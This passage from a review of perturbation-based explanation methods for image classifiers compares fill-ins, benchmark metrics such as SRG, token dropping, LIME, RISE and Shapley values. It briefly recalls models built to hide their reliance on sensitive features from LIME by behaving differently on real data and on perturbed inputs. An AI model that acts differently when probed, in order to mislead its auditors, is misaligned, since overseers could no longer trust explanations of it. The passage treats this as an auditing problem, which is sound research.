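With **blur**, which error is larger depends on the strength of the filter. Jain and colleagues found that blurring the hidden patches biased the ResNet less than filling them with plain colours, but they could still roughly guess the label of a completely blurred picture by eye. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, point out that a weak blur hardly disturbs the network but also removes little information, while a very strong one is effectively a constant colour. They set the strength so that accuracy on completely blurred pictures fell to zero.

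**Inpainting**, which fills a hidden region based on its surroundings, works better on some regions than on others. When Agarwal and Nguyen inpainted birds, the results were realistic scenes without birds, but when they inpainted the background, the program added feathers and beaks to it. Inpainting made LIME maps more stable when they changed LIME's settings. With 150 superpixels, the average rank correlation between maps rose from 0.155 to 0.379. For sliding-patch maps, the correlation fell from 0.404 to 0.317, but two other measures of similarity improved.

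**Diffusion models**, which generate pictures by turning noise into an image step by step, produce the most convincing fillings, but this can be a problem. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, imagine a classifier that tells huskies from wolves only by the snow behind them. Whether someone hides the snow or the dog, the generator fills the gap with snow to match the rest of the picture. The snow then seems unimportant, even though the classifier relies on nothing else.

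*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills holes with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The test includes only classes that the generator can draw, because the generator fails on some of ImageNet's finer distinctions. The test also removes at most 50 per cent of the picture, because the generator often adds another object when the holes are larger.

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the same generator in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* to study a network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs. When they replaced the seals with ice or water, the network found no seals in 36 of 44 pictures. When they pasted the seals from each picture onto 15 new backgrounds, including offices and cities, the network missed them in only 42 of 660 pictures. These results are good evidence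 that the network relies on the seals themselves.

Replacing the seals with boats was less informative. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a plausible boat, and the network identified half of those boats as seals. Sometimes two replacements looked much the same to a person, but the network detected no seal in one and a seal with confidence 0.45 in the other. A single generated sample can therefore mislead, even if it looks realistic.

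Picard and colleagues tested whether any of 11 fill-ins could remove information without making the picture strange. They measured strangeness as the distance between the network's internal features for the altered picture and those for the most similar training image. Among the existing fill-ins, those that removed more information also made the picture stranger. Most of them were also not neutral, since the network confidently predicted some class for a picture containing only the fill-in.

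They propose generating a blank image for each network by adjusting a picture until all the features entering the network's last layer are close to zero. These images look very different from one network to the next, which suggests that no single colour is blank for every model. This fill-in gave a better balance between the two aims, but it still ignores the rest of the photograph, so a partly filled picture can have visible seams.

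### Forty ways of hiding regions

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much each of these choices matters. They compared five fill-ins:

- the mean colour of the dataset
- a colour drawn from the picture itself
- pixels from a random training picture
- simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels
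- inpainting by a diffusion model

Their reliability score needs no attribution method. They hide the n regions of a picture in random order and average the probability of the original class along the way:

R = average over random orders of (1/n) · Σ_s P_c(x with s regions hidden)

A high R means that the classifier still recognises the picture from what remains. Filling the hidden region with a diffusion model gave the highest R. Filling it with pixels from another training picture gave a low R, even though each filling was a piece of a real photograph. This was probably because the classifier received contradictory evidence.

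Blücher and colleagues then varied one choice at a time, from one extreme to the other, and recorded the typical spread in R:

| Choice | Spread in R |
|---|---|
| Fill-in | 0.188 |
| Number of superpixels | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of superpixels | 0.037 |

The fill-in mattered most, but its effect depended on the size and shape of the superpixels. Plain colours and pixels from other pictures were more reliable with a few large superpixels, while inpainting was more reliable with many small ones, since small holes are easier to fill convincingly. Outlines that followed whole objects lowered R for inpainting but raised it for the simple fill-ins, because the outline revealed the object.

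The model's training also made a large difference. A standard ResNet-50 performed badly on pictures with mean-coloured patches. A second ResNet-50, trained with heavily altered copies of the pictures, often recognised the original class with most of the picture covered. Missingness bias can therefore differ between convolutional networks with the same architecture, and a person can't judge how strange a masked picture is for a model just by looking at the picture.

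An important weakness of R as a measure of reliability is that leakage raises it. A fill-in that restored every hidden pixel exactly would leave the probability unchanged and get the best possible score, although it removed no information. The diffusion model's high score could partly reflect how well it guesses the hidden content.

### Contradictory rankings

To see how this affects comparisons between attribution methods, Blücher and colleagues combined the five fill-ins with four superpixel counts and the two ResNets, giving 40 set-ups. In each set-up, they ranked several methods on 100 ImageNet pictures. They removed either the most important regions first, where a better method makes the classifier's output fall faster, or the least important first, where a better method makes it fall more slowly.

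The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings with most-important-first removal and 23 with least-important-first. The table shows how the rankings of three methods changed. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the network using its own rules instead of the plain gradient.

| Fill-in | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training picture | Most important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |
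| Training picture | Least important | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion | Most important | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion | Least important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |

An evaluator could make integrated gradients come first or last by choosing the set-up. In the least reliable set-ups, even a random ranking beat established methods.

Picard and colleagues proved that such reversals occur even in a linear model, so they aren't specific to deep networks. For example, a model might compute the score x₁ + 3x₂ from x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1. Setting an input to zero measures loss. It changes the score by 0.9 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂, so x₁ matters more, and gradient times input gives the right order. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 measures sensitivity instead. It changes the score by an average of 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, so x₂ matters more,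 and the plain gradient gives the right order.

In tests on a ResNet-50, deletion rankings varied greatly with the fill-in. Rankings were more stable in the insertion test, which starts from a picture consisting only of fill-in. But about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from pictures that were very unlike the training images, so the stability may only mean that the test consistently measures how the network handles strange pictures.

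### The symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how much room a fill-in leaves for a method to improve on chance. Let MIF and LIF be the areas under the deletion curves for most-important-first and least-important-first removal. A random ranking gives R for both, so a method's improvement over chance is R − MIF in the first test and LIF − R in the second. The first improvement can't exceed R, and the second can't exceed 1 − R. If random removal already brings the probability close to zero, a good method has little room to do better by hiding important regions first.

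The symmetric relevance gain, or SRG, adds the two improvements:

SRG = (R − MIF) + (LIF − R) = LIF − MIF

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose that with grey, R is 0.30 and a method gets MIF = 0.15 and LIF = 0.50, while with a diffusion model, R is 0.60 and the same method gets MIF = 0.40 and LIF = 0.75. Removing important regions first improves on R by 0.15 with grey and 0.20 with diffusion. Removing unimportant regions first improves on R by 0.20 with grey and 0.15 with diffusion. SRG is 0.35 in both cases.

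With SRG, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 different rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The variance of LRP's result across the set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate improvements.

Blücher and colleagues then compared a wider range of methods on the standard ResNet-50, with 25 superpixels and simple inpainting. Shapley values scored 0.47, LRP 0.35, prediction difference analysis 0.33, the plain gradient 0.25, integrated gradients 0.23 and gradient times input 0.05. The removal methods scored well partly because they used the same fill-in as the test, but Shapley values still scored 0.40 when computed with the mean colour, the fill-in that least matched the test's.

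SRG cancels the average level of the probability, but not every effect of the fill-in. In Picard and colleagues' tests, which used more attribution methods and other fill-ins, SRG rankings were not entirely consistent. Looking at the two parts of SRG separately can also be useful. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) uses the same difference to test a method called BiCAM on vision transformers, with patches set to zero. On ImageNet, BiCAM did slightly worse than its closest rival when important patches were removed first (0.165 against 0.161, where lower is better), but it won overall because it did better when unimportant patches were removed first (0.548 against 0.530, where higher is better).

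A simpler precaution is to repeat the test with another fill-in. *MambaLIFT* (2026) does this for an attribution method designed for VMamba, a newer type of image network. The method beat an existing one whether hidden regions were filled with the mean colour or blurred, so its advantage is less likely to come from one particular fill-in.

### Dropping tokens

An experimenter can remove a region from a vision transformer's input without filling it. The network cuts the picture into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers compare tokens with one another and accept any number of them, so the experimenter can delete the region's tokens before those layers run.

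Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. On the flatworm photograph, it either kept the label "flatworm" or changed it to "sea slug". Over the whole set, its labels stayed spread across the classes, and when a label changed, the new one was usually related to the original. Its LIME maps also agreed perfectly across fill-in colours, but this was guaranteed because there was no fill-in.

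The test of hiding the top-ranked patches gives better evidence. The ViT-S's labels changed fastest when patches were hidden in the order given by its own LIME map, and next fastest with the map from a second ViT-S. The ResNet's map and a random ranking had little effect. Token dropping therefore distinguished a map of this network from a map of another. Blücher and colleagues also found that token dropping and diffusion fill-ins had similar effects on a vision transformer's predictions and internal activations. Such different techniques are unlikely to share the same artefact, so this similarity counts in favour of both.

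In another experiment, Jain and colleagues hid the people in 21,634 everyday photographs and checked whether the networks still listed the same objects in the rest of the image. The ViT's list changed less than the ResNet's. This result is harder to interpret, because a person can be real evidence for a surfboard or a tennis racket, and a network that used such evidence properly would change its answer when the person was hidden.

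Part of the advantage comes from the network itself, since a ViT-S with blacked-out patches also showed much less bias than the ResNet. Sridhar and colleagues found, using brain scans, that this does not hold for every transformer. Token dropping also works only on networks that accept a variable number of patches. Superpixels rarely follow the borders of the tokens, so Jain and colleagues had to drop every token that a hidden superpixel touched, which removed more than they intended. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the shape of the gap may still reveal something about what was there.

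### Changing the model or its output

If masked pictures are strange to a network because it never saw any in training, one remedy is to train it on some. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks on pictures with half of the patches removed at random. The ResNet then kept its labels for much longer as patches were removed, and hiding the top-ranked patches now distinguished its own LIME map from the others. The ViT hardly changed. ROAR, a benchmark that retrains networks on masked pictures, uses the same idea.

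Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, added black pixels and squares to half of the batches of training images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2 to 74.7 per cent, and on a collection of food photographs from 83.5 to 81.5 per cent. They scored attribution methods by the area between the two deletion curves, the same difference as in SRG but computed from scores before softmax. These are the results for the food photographs:

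| Method | Ordinary training | Training with masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

The first three methods, unlike the fourth, distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. After the new training, hiding the evidence against a class raised that class's score, as it should. Brocki and Chung think artefacts had obscured this effect in the ordinary network.

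That is plausible, but the two columns describe different networks. The second network may have learned to use other evidence, or to respond more simply when pixels turn black. The test also used black as the fill-in, which favours methods that multiply by the input, as in the linear example. Someone who wants to debug a classifier already in use would be learning about a similar network instead of that classifier.

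Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its output. They take the scores z for all the classes and compute

z′ = W·z + b

choosing the numbers in W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the clean one. This problem has no false optimum in which the search could get stuck. The correction often reduced the bias as much as retraining did, or more, without lowering accuracy. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of hidden patches, since the bias grows with the area hidden.

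The method needs the model's scores for every class, which a public interface may not supply. W and b contain 6 numbers for two classes but 1,001,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the correction can easily overfit. The training target is also questionable when the hidden patches contain the decisive evidence. If they cover the whole tumour, "healthy" or "uncertain" would be a reasonable answer, but training still pushes the correction towards "tumour".

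### Discounting or estimating the artefact

In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) keep the simple fill-ins but reduce the predicted probability for abnormal pictures. A second network gives each masked picture an inlier score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if the picture looks at least as normal as the original and 0 if it looks no more normal than a completely grey image. The researchers multiply the classifier's probability by this score, so a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.30 when the inlier score is 0.5.

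This makes sense for methods such as RISE, which average the predictions for many randomly masked pictures. With a plain score drop, it can make an unimportant region look important. Suppose that hiding some grass lowers the beagle probability from 0.71 to 0.70, but the masked picture has an inlier score of 0.8. The discounted probability is 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the drop grows from 0.01 to 0.15 because the masked picture looks strange. The weighting also depends on what counts as normal for the second network, which may differ from what counts as normal for the classifier.

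In their earlier paper, Brocki and Chung try to estimate the artefact by comparing orders of removal. Let F be the loss of accuracy, summed along the curve, when they blur the most important pixels first, and U the loss when they blur the least important first. Each is the sum of an information part and an artefact part:

F = F_info + F_art and U = U_info + U_art

If lost information can never improve accuracy, U_art is at most U. The artefact may be stronger in one order than in the other, however, because important pixels tend to form different patterns from unimportant ones. To estimate that difference, they apply each picture's mask to an unrelated picture, shifted by a random amount. The mask now says nothing about which pixels matter, so the information parts should be about equal, and the difference between the two losses, F* − U*, should come from the artefacts. This gives

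F_art ≤ U + F* − U*

Suppose F is 0.10, U is 0.02, F* is 0.05 and U* is 0.04. The artefact accounts for at most 0.03 of the loss, and lost information accounts for between 0.07 and 0.10. On a ResNet-50, ranges calculated this way were narrow enough to rank four gradient methods, all of which did better than a random order.

The bound assumes that the two parts are separate and add up, and that a mask disturbs an unrelated picture as much as the one it was made for. It fails if hiding a distracting object corrects a label, because the gain would conceal part of the artefact. Within those limits it is useful for checking a comparison of methods, but it applies to averages over many pictures and can't correct the map for a single photograph.

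### Small changes to the picture or the model

The choice between marginal and conditional replacement also affects how far importance scores can move when something else changes slightly. Lin and colleagues derive upper limits for this. They assume that the model's output changes by at most L times the size of a change to the input and never exceeds B in absolute value. For leave-one-out with d features, the scores for two similar inputs x and x′ then satisfy

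‖scores(x) − scores(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · K · ‖x − x′‖

K = L with constant or marginal replacement, and K = L + 2BM with conditional replacement, where M limits how quickly the likely content of the hidden region changes with the visible part. The 2BM term arises because a slight change to the visible dog may alter what the fill-in model predicts for the gap. If d = 49, L = 1, B = 1 and M = 2, a change to the image can move the scores by up to 14 times its size with a grey fill-in and up to 70 times with a conditional one.

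Conditional replacement has the advantage when the model changes. Lin and colleagues show that the scores for two models can differ by at most 2√d times the largest difference between the models' outputs. For conditional replacement, that largest difference is taken only over realistic inputs, while for constant and marginal replacement it is taken over all inputs, including unrealistic ones.

Earlier researchers built models that hid their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and similar methods by behaving differently on real data and on the odd inputs that removal creates. Perfect conditional replacement would never produce an odd input, so two models that agreed on all realistic data would get the same scores, but real inpainting only approximates this.

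Lin and colleagues call their limits conservative because they cover the worst case for any input, so a larger limit for conditional replacement doesn't show that its scores vary more in practice. In their experiments, networks trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had more stable removal scores, so some of the instability comes from the network rather than the fill-in.

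## Does removing one region at a time miss shared evidence?

Leave-one-out would be unreliable even with a perfect fill-in, one that removed exactly what a region contained and added nothing. The method can miss evidence that regions share, as with the ear that a program cut into two halves. Two small cases show how its scores go wrong. Let v(S) be the classifier's output when only the regions in S are visible, and suppose that only two regions, A and B, matter.

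**Either region suffices.** A photograph shows two beagles, A and B, and the output for "beagle" is 1 if at least one of them is visible and 0 if both are hidden. So v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 1, and v(∅) = 0. Hiding one dog doesn't change the output because the other is still visible. Leave-one-out therefore gives each dog a score of 0, although hiding both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

**The classifier needs both regions.** A photograph shows one beagle, and the output is 1 only if the beagle's muzzle and ears are both visible, so v(AB) = 1 and the other three values are 0. As with the product x₁x₂, hiding either region lowers the output by 1, so the two drops add up to 2.

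| Score given to each region | Two dogs | Muzzle and ears |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, v(AB) − v(B) | 0 | 1 |
| One region alone, v(A) − v(∅) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Showing one region alone makes the opposite mistakes. Its scores add up to 2 for the two dogs and to 0 for the muzzle and ears. The Shapley value is the average of the two rows above it, because A comes before B in half of the possible orders. Its scores always add up to the correct total of 1. But it gives the same scores for two photographs that the classifier handles in opposite ways, so you can't tell from a score of ½ whether covering one region would change the output.

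The interaction term does separate the two cases:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

For the two dogs, the term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the regions duplicate each other. For the muzzle and ears, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so each contributes more when the other is present. The term also equals the leave-one-out score minus the score of the region alone. In a picture with many regions, that difference measures how one region interacts with all the rest taken together, and it needs only two runs per region, plus one each for the full and empty pictures. The run that shows a single region is the weak point because nearly all of that picture is fill-in.

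Gradients can also miss shared evidence. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to zero doesn't change the output, and both derivatives are zero. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the inputs. With a reference of zero, it gives each input a score of ½. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, but it also gives them for the product x₁x₂, where both inputs are needed. Like the Shapley value, it therefore can't distinguish a case where either input is enough from one where both are needed.

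### How often is one region enough?

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes real photographs in which a small patch was enough for the network to recognise the object, yet removing that patch did not lower its confidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues measured how common this is. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that preserved at least 90 per cent of a VGG network's original confidence when the rest of the image was blacked out or blurred. About 80 per cent of the images had such a set with ten patches or fewer.

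Their widest search found two or more non-overlapping sets of patches in 18 per cent of the pictures. The paper also reports an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per picture, but its percentages imply about 1.2, so the exact frequency is uncertain.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, used a search that is not tied to a grid. On 3,923 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, they found at least two separate sufficient regions in 48 per cent of the pictures when each region had to keep 90 per cent of the original confidence, and in 92 per cent when only the label had to stay the same. The search by Shitole and colleagues, run on the same pictures with the 90 per cent threshold, found two or more in 30 per cent. In a photograph of a tennis player labelled "racket", two of the sufficient regions contained part of the racket.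 A third showed part of the player's shorts, and the network's confidence in "racket" was slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for the pieces of racket (about 0.23). Leave-one-out could easily miss this fault, because the racket stays visible while the shorts are hidden.

These counts come from mostly covered pictures, where missingness bias is worst. Even when either of two regions is sufficient alone, hiding one may lower the class score, since the network may respond differently to the other region when the rest of the scene is visible. Still, shared evidence is evidently common. Chockler and colleagues found fewer alternative regions for a vision transformer than for the ResNet, so the amount of shared evidence also varies between networks.

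Shitole and colleagues describe a classifier's decision as an "or" of several "ands", such as "muzzle and ears, or the second dog". A list with one score per region can't represent such a rule. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, therefore divide a picture into sufficient and necessary parts. In this example, either dog is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Recognizing the first dog requires both its muzzle and its ears.

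Chockler and colleagues rank pixels by degree of responsibility, which keeps part of this distinction. A pixel's score is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group that includes the pixel and whose removal changes the label, counting only groups in which every member is needed for the change. Applied to whole regions, this gives each of the two dogs ½, because the label changes only when both are removed. The muzzle and the ears get 1 each, because removing either one is enough to change the label. Unlike Shapley values, these scores do not have to add up to a fixed total.

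### LIME: a linear fit to random masks

Hiding many regions at once is the usual way to detect shared evidence, and the main methods differ in how they turn the results into one score per region. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a linear model:

1. Divide the picture into d superpixels. Describe each masked version by a list z with a 1 for every visible superpixel and a 0 for every grey one.
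2. Draw many such lists at random and run the classifier on the corresponding pictures. A common version, which *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) sets out, keeps each superpixel with probability ½.
3. Give each masked picture the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets.
4. Select the K most useful superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero.
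5. Fit g(z) = b₀ + Σ b_i z_i to the outputs by weighted least squares, and take b_i as the importance of superpixel i.

With two regions, there are four possible masks. If all four have equal weight, the best-fitting coefficients are ½ for each dog, and ½ each for the muzzle and the ears. In both cases, the fitted value is off by 0.25 for every mask.

LIME's scores depend on the weights. Suppose that each hidden region halves the weight, so that the full picture has weight 1, each picture with one region hidden has ½ and the empty picture has ¼. LIME then gives each dog ⅓, and the muzzle and ears ⅔ each. As σ shrinks, nearly complete pictures dominate the fit and the scores approach the leave-one-out values of 0 and 1. More generally, Covert and colleagues prove that LIME without a penalty on the coefficients can reproduce leave-one-out, the score of one region alone or the Shapley value,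 depending on the weights. Two LIME maps of the same photograph can therefore score shared evidence differently just because they used different values of σ.

LIME assumes that the effects of regions roughly add up for masked pictures close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear model may not exist if the classifier is highly nonlinear there, and they suggest reporting how well the linear model fits. They also describe a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which superpixels can't explain. The tint is in every superpixel, so this is an extreme case of shared evidence.

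### RISE: the average output when a pixel is visible

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, fit no model and need no superpixels. They define a pixel's importance as the average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible. For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels the procedure is:

1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with zeros and ones, each with probability ½.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 and cut out a window of 224 by 224 at a random position. The mask now has soft edges and values between 0 and 1.
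3. Multiply the picture by the mask and record the class probability f.
4. Repeat with N masks M_k. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for a VGG16 and 8,000 for a ResNet-50.
5. Give each pixel λ the score (1/(N · ½)) · Σ_k f(x ⊙ M_k) · M_k(λ), where ⊙ multiplies picture and mask pixel by pixel.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose coarse, smooth masks because masking each pixel independently can change the classifier's output erratically and would create far too many possible masks to sample. The main assumption is that the classifier's output on half-hidden images shows which parts matter in the full image.

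If RISE switches whole regions on and off, each of the two dogs scores 1, since the output is always 1 when that dog is visible. The muzzle and the ears score ½ each. A patch of irrelevant grass scores ¾ in the photograph of the two dogs and ¼ in the other, because that is how often the output is 1. The relevant regions therefore score ¼ more than the grass in both photographs. A heatmap rescaled to its own range shows only such differences, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

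Covert and colleagues explain that RISE gives the grass a non-zero score because it leaves out the masks that hide the region being scored. Subtracting the average output over those masks from the RISE score gives the Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power. It is 0 for the grass and ½ for each important region in both photographs.

Random masking works poorly when an image contains many copies of the same evidence. Suppose a picture shows ten beagles, and any one of them is enough for the classifier to recognize the breed. Hiding one dog then changes the result only if the other nine are already hidden. If each dog is visible half the time, that happens in about one mask in 512, so each dog has a Banzhaf value of about 0.002, hardly better than the 0 from leave-one-out. Each dog's Shapley value is 0.1.

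### Shapley values: every order of appearance

The Shapley value of region i is a weighted average of the difference it makes to every set S of other regions:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of regions in S, and the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. With 49 regions the sum has 2⁴⁸ terms, so in practice people sample orders:

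1. Put the regions in a random order.
2. Start with every region hidden and reveal them one by one, running the classifier after each step.
3. Credit each region with the change in output when it appears.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

Each order gives one estimate for every region. The changes along an order add up to v(all regions) − v(∅), so the estimates have the correct total even after a few orders, though individual scores may still be far off.

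*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists the four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together: the scores add up to the total, regions with interchangeable roles get equal scores, a region that never makes a difference gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of the scores for each. But the axioms don't make v(S) meaningful. The average includes pictures with only one or two regions visible, so it is affected by what the fill-in does to nearly empty images.

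The methods weight the same masks differently, as Lin and colleagues' table of weights shows. With 49 regions, the Shapley value puts 1/49 of its weight on the leave-one-out drop and 1/49 on each other number of visible regions. RISE and the Banzhaf value weight all sets of regions equally. About 95 per cent of these sets contain between 18 and 31 regions, so the scores from both methods depend almost entirely on images that are roughly half covered.

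### Measuring the interaction itself

John Harsanyi's 1963 theorem explains why the Shapley value can't distinguish duplicates from partners. As *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) restates it, a region's Shapley value is the region's effect on its own plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Each of the two dogs gets 1 + ½ · (−1) = ½, and the muzzle gets the same value, 0 + ½ · (+1) = ½. *InstaSHAP* (2025) finds the same even division when the input features are correlated, and distinguishes synergy from redundancy by looking at the interactions before they are divided among the features.

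With more than two regions, the interaction between A and B depends on what else is visible. The Shapley interaction index averages it over every set S of the other regions:

I(A, B) = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · [ v(S with A and B) − v(S with A) − v(S with B) + v(S) ]

Positive and negative interactions can cancel in this average. Suppose any two of three regions, A, B and C, are enough for the label. When C is hidden, the classifier needs both A and B, so their interaction is +1. When C is visible, either A or B is enough, so their interaction is −1. The index is therefore 0, the same as if A and B did not interact. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives the general version, in which a classifier outputs 1 once half of its features are present.

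*Faith-Shap* (2022) raises a different objection, that the scores for single regions and pairs no longer add up to the output. For the two dogs, they give ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, although the output is 1. The Shapley-Taylor index corrects the total by scoring each dog by the effect it has on its own, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In the three-region example, it gives every pair +⅓, which makes the total correct but hides the change of sign.

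A picture with 49 regions has 1,176 pairs and far more groups of three or more. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra and Clifford, 2026) narrows the search with second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one pixel changes with another. The mixed second derivative is +1 for the product x₁x₂ and −1 for x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, a smooth version of "either suffices". Both values match the interaction terms. The method merges interacting pairs into larger sets, guided by outlines from the segmentation program Segment Anything, and then scores each set as a unit. Because the search starts from pairs that interact locally, it seems better suited to grouping the parts of one dog than to grouping two dogs at opposite ends of a photograph.

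### What this classifier uses and what another could learn

All of these methods examine a trained classifier. Retraining, as in leave-one-covariate-out, also accounts for evidence the classifier could have learned to use but didn't.

In a hypothetical set of dog-show photographs, a coloured sign beside each dog indicates which of ten breeds it is. A classifier has learned to identify the breed from the sign alone. The table gives invented accuracies for this classifier, in per cent, including 95 with everything visible.

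| Hidden in every picture | Same classifier | Classifier retrained on the masked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 10 | 94 |
| Dog | 95 | 95 |
| Sign and dog | 10 | 10 |

The 85-point drop in the finished classifier's accuracy measures how many more mistakes it will make at a show without signs. The 1-point drop after retraining measures how much accuracy would be out of reach if no classifier could use the signs. This small drop doesn't show that the original classifier ignored them. The zero drop for the dog doesn't prove by itself that the finished classifier ignores dogs, since it might have used either clue as a backup for the other. The last row rules this out, because with a backup, hiding the sign alone would have lowered accuracy only a little, and hiding both would have lowered it a lot.

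Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, classified stars, galaxies and quasars from a catalogue. They measured performance by macro-F1, an average over the classes of a score that penalises both missed and false detections. Shuffling the redshifts, which reflect distance for galaxies and quasars, gave a permutation importance of 0.531 for the finished model, but retraining without redshift lowered macro-F1 only from 0.983 to 0.954. The objects' colours carry much of the same information, and for galaxies several colours have rank correlations with redshift between 0.85 and 0.89.

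Retraining without redshift also changed the importance of the other features. Three measures of an object's apparent size had importances of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005 when Sadeghi and Karami shuffled them one at a time, and 0.0021 when they shuffled all three together. In the retrained model, their joint importance was 0.142, about 68 times as high. The retrained model also recognised 68 per cent of one group of distant galaxies, compared with 1.6 per cent for the original. The original had learned to classify objects with a large redshift as quasars, because its training data contained hardly any galaxies that far away.

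Shapley values can also use retrained models. Covert and colleagues describe a 2009 method that trains a separate model for every subset of features. In the dog show example, it would give the sign and the dog almost equal credit. This correctly describes the information in the photographs but misdescribes the classifier that ignores dogs.

### Giving credit to correlated groups

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose someone trains the dog-show classifier twice from different random starting points, and it learns to rely on the sign the first time and the dog the second. A ranking that is faithful to both classifiers has to change between runs, while one that always puts the same clue first is wrong about one of the classifiers. Ranking the clues as tied avoids both problems but leaves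 the ranking incomplete.

How much this matters depends on the purpose, as in the earlier contrast between an engineer checking a model and a scientist studying a disease. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) distinguishes crediting every input that carries a signal from choosing the smallest set of inputs without duplicates.

If the groups are known, scoring each group as a unit avoids dividing or double-counting its evidence. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, do this without removing anything. For each example in a dataset, they subtract a typical value from a feature and from the model's output and multiply the two results. With N the sum of these products and D the sum of their absolute values, the score is

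½ · (1 + N/D)

CIR is 1 if the feature and the output always move in the same direction and 0 if they always move in opposite directions. The group version, BlockCIR, adds up the products of all the features in a group. Both scores need little computation because the model never has to run again, but they measure correlation with the output, not whether the model uses the features. If two features are exact copies and the model ignores one of them, both get the same score.

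The Owen value is still based on removing regions. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains that it first divides the credit between groups and then divides each group's share among its members. In the example of the two beagles, any visible part of either dog is enough for the label. If a segmentation program cuts the left dog into three superpixels and leaves the right dog whole, the ordinary Shapley value gives each of the four superpixels ¼. The left dog therefore gets ¾ in total and the right dog ¼, only because of how the program cut them. The Owen value, with one group per dog, gives each dog ½ and each piece of the left dog ⅙, but someone must still specify which superpixels belong to the same dog.

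## How far does the choice of regions decide the answer?

Cutting the left dog into three superpixels raised its total Shapley value from ½ to ¾, although the photograph and the classifier stayed the same. Every removal method is susceptible to this problem to some degree, because it can only score the regions it hides, and redrawing those regions changes what it measures.

### Small regions and large ones

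If we divide a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 200 equal regions, each covers about 251 pixels, or half a per cent of the picture. Hiding one on the beagle's ear may hardly change the score, because the rest of the ear stays visible. With ten regions, each covers about 5,000 pixels. Hiding one will usually have a clear effect, but the region probably includes some sleeve as well as the ear, and fill-in now replaces a tenth of the picture.

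A region that contains two things gets one score for both. Suppose hiding the ear lowers the beagle score by 0.9, while hiding a nearby piece of sleeve raises it by 0.4. If the effects add, hiding a region that contains both lowers the score by 0.5. The map then understates the ear's effect and shows the sleeve as evidence for "beagle", although it is evidence against "beagle".

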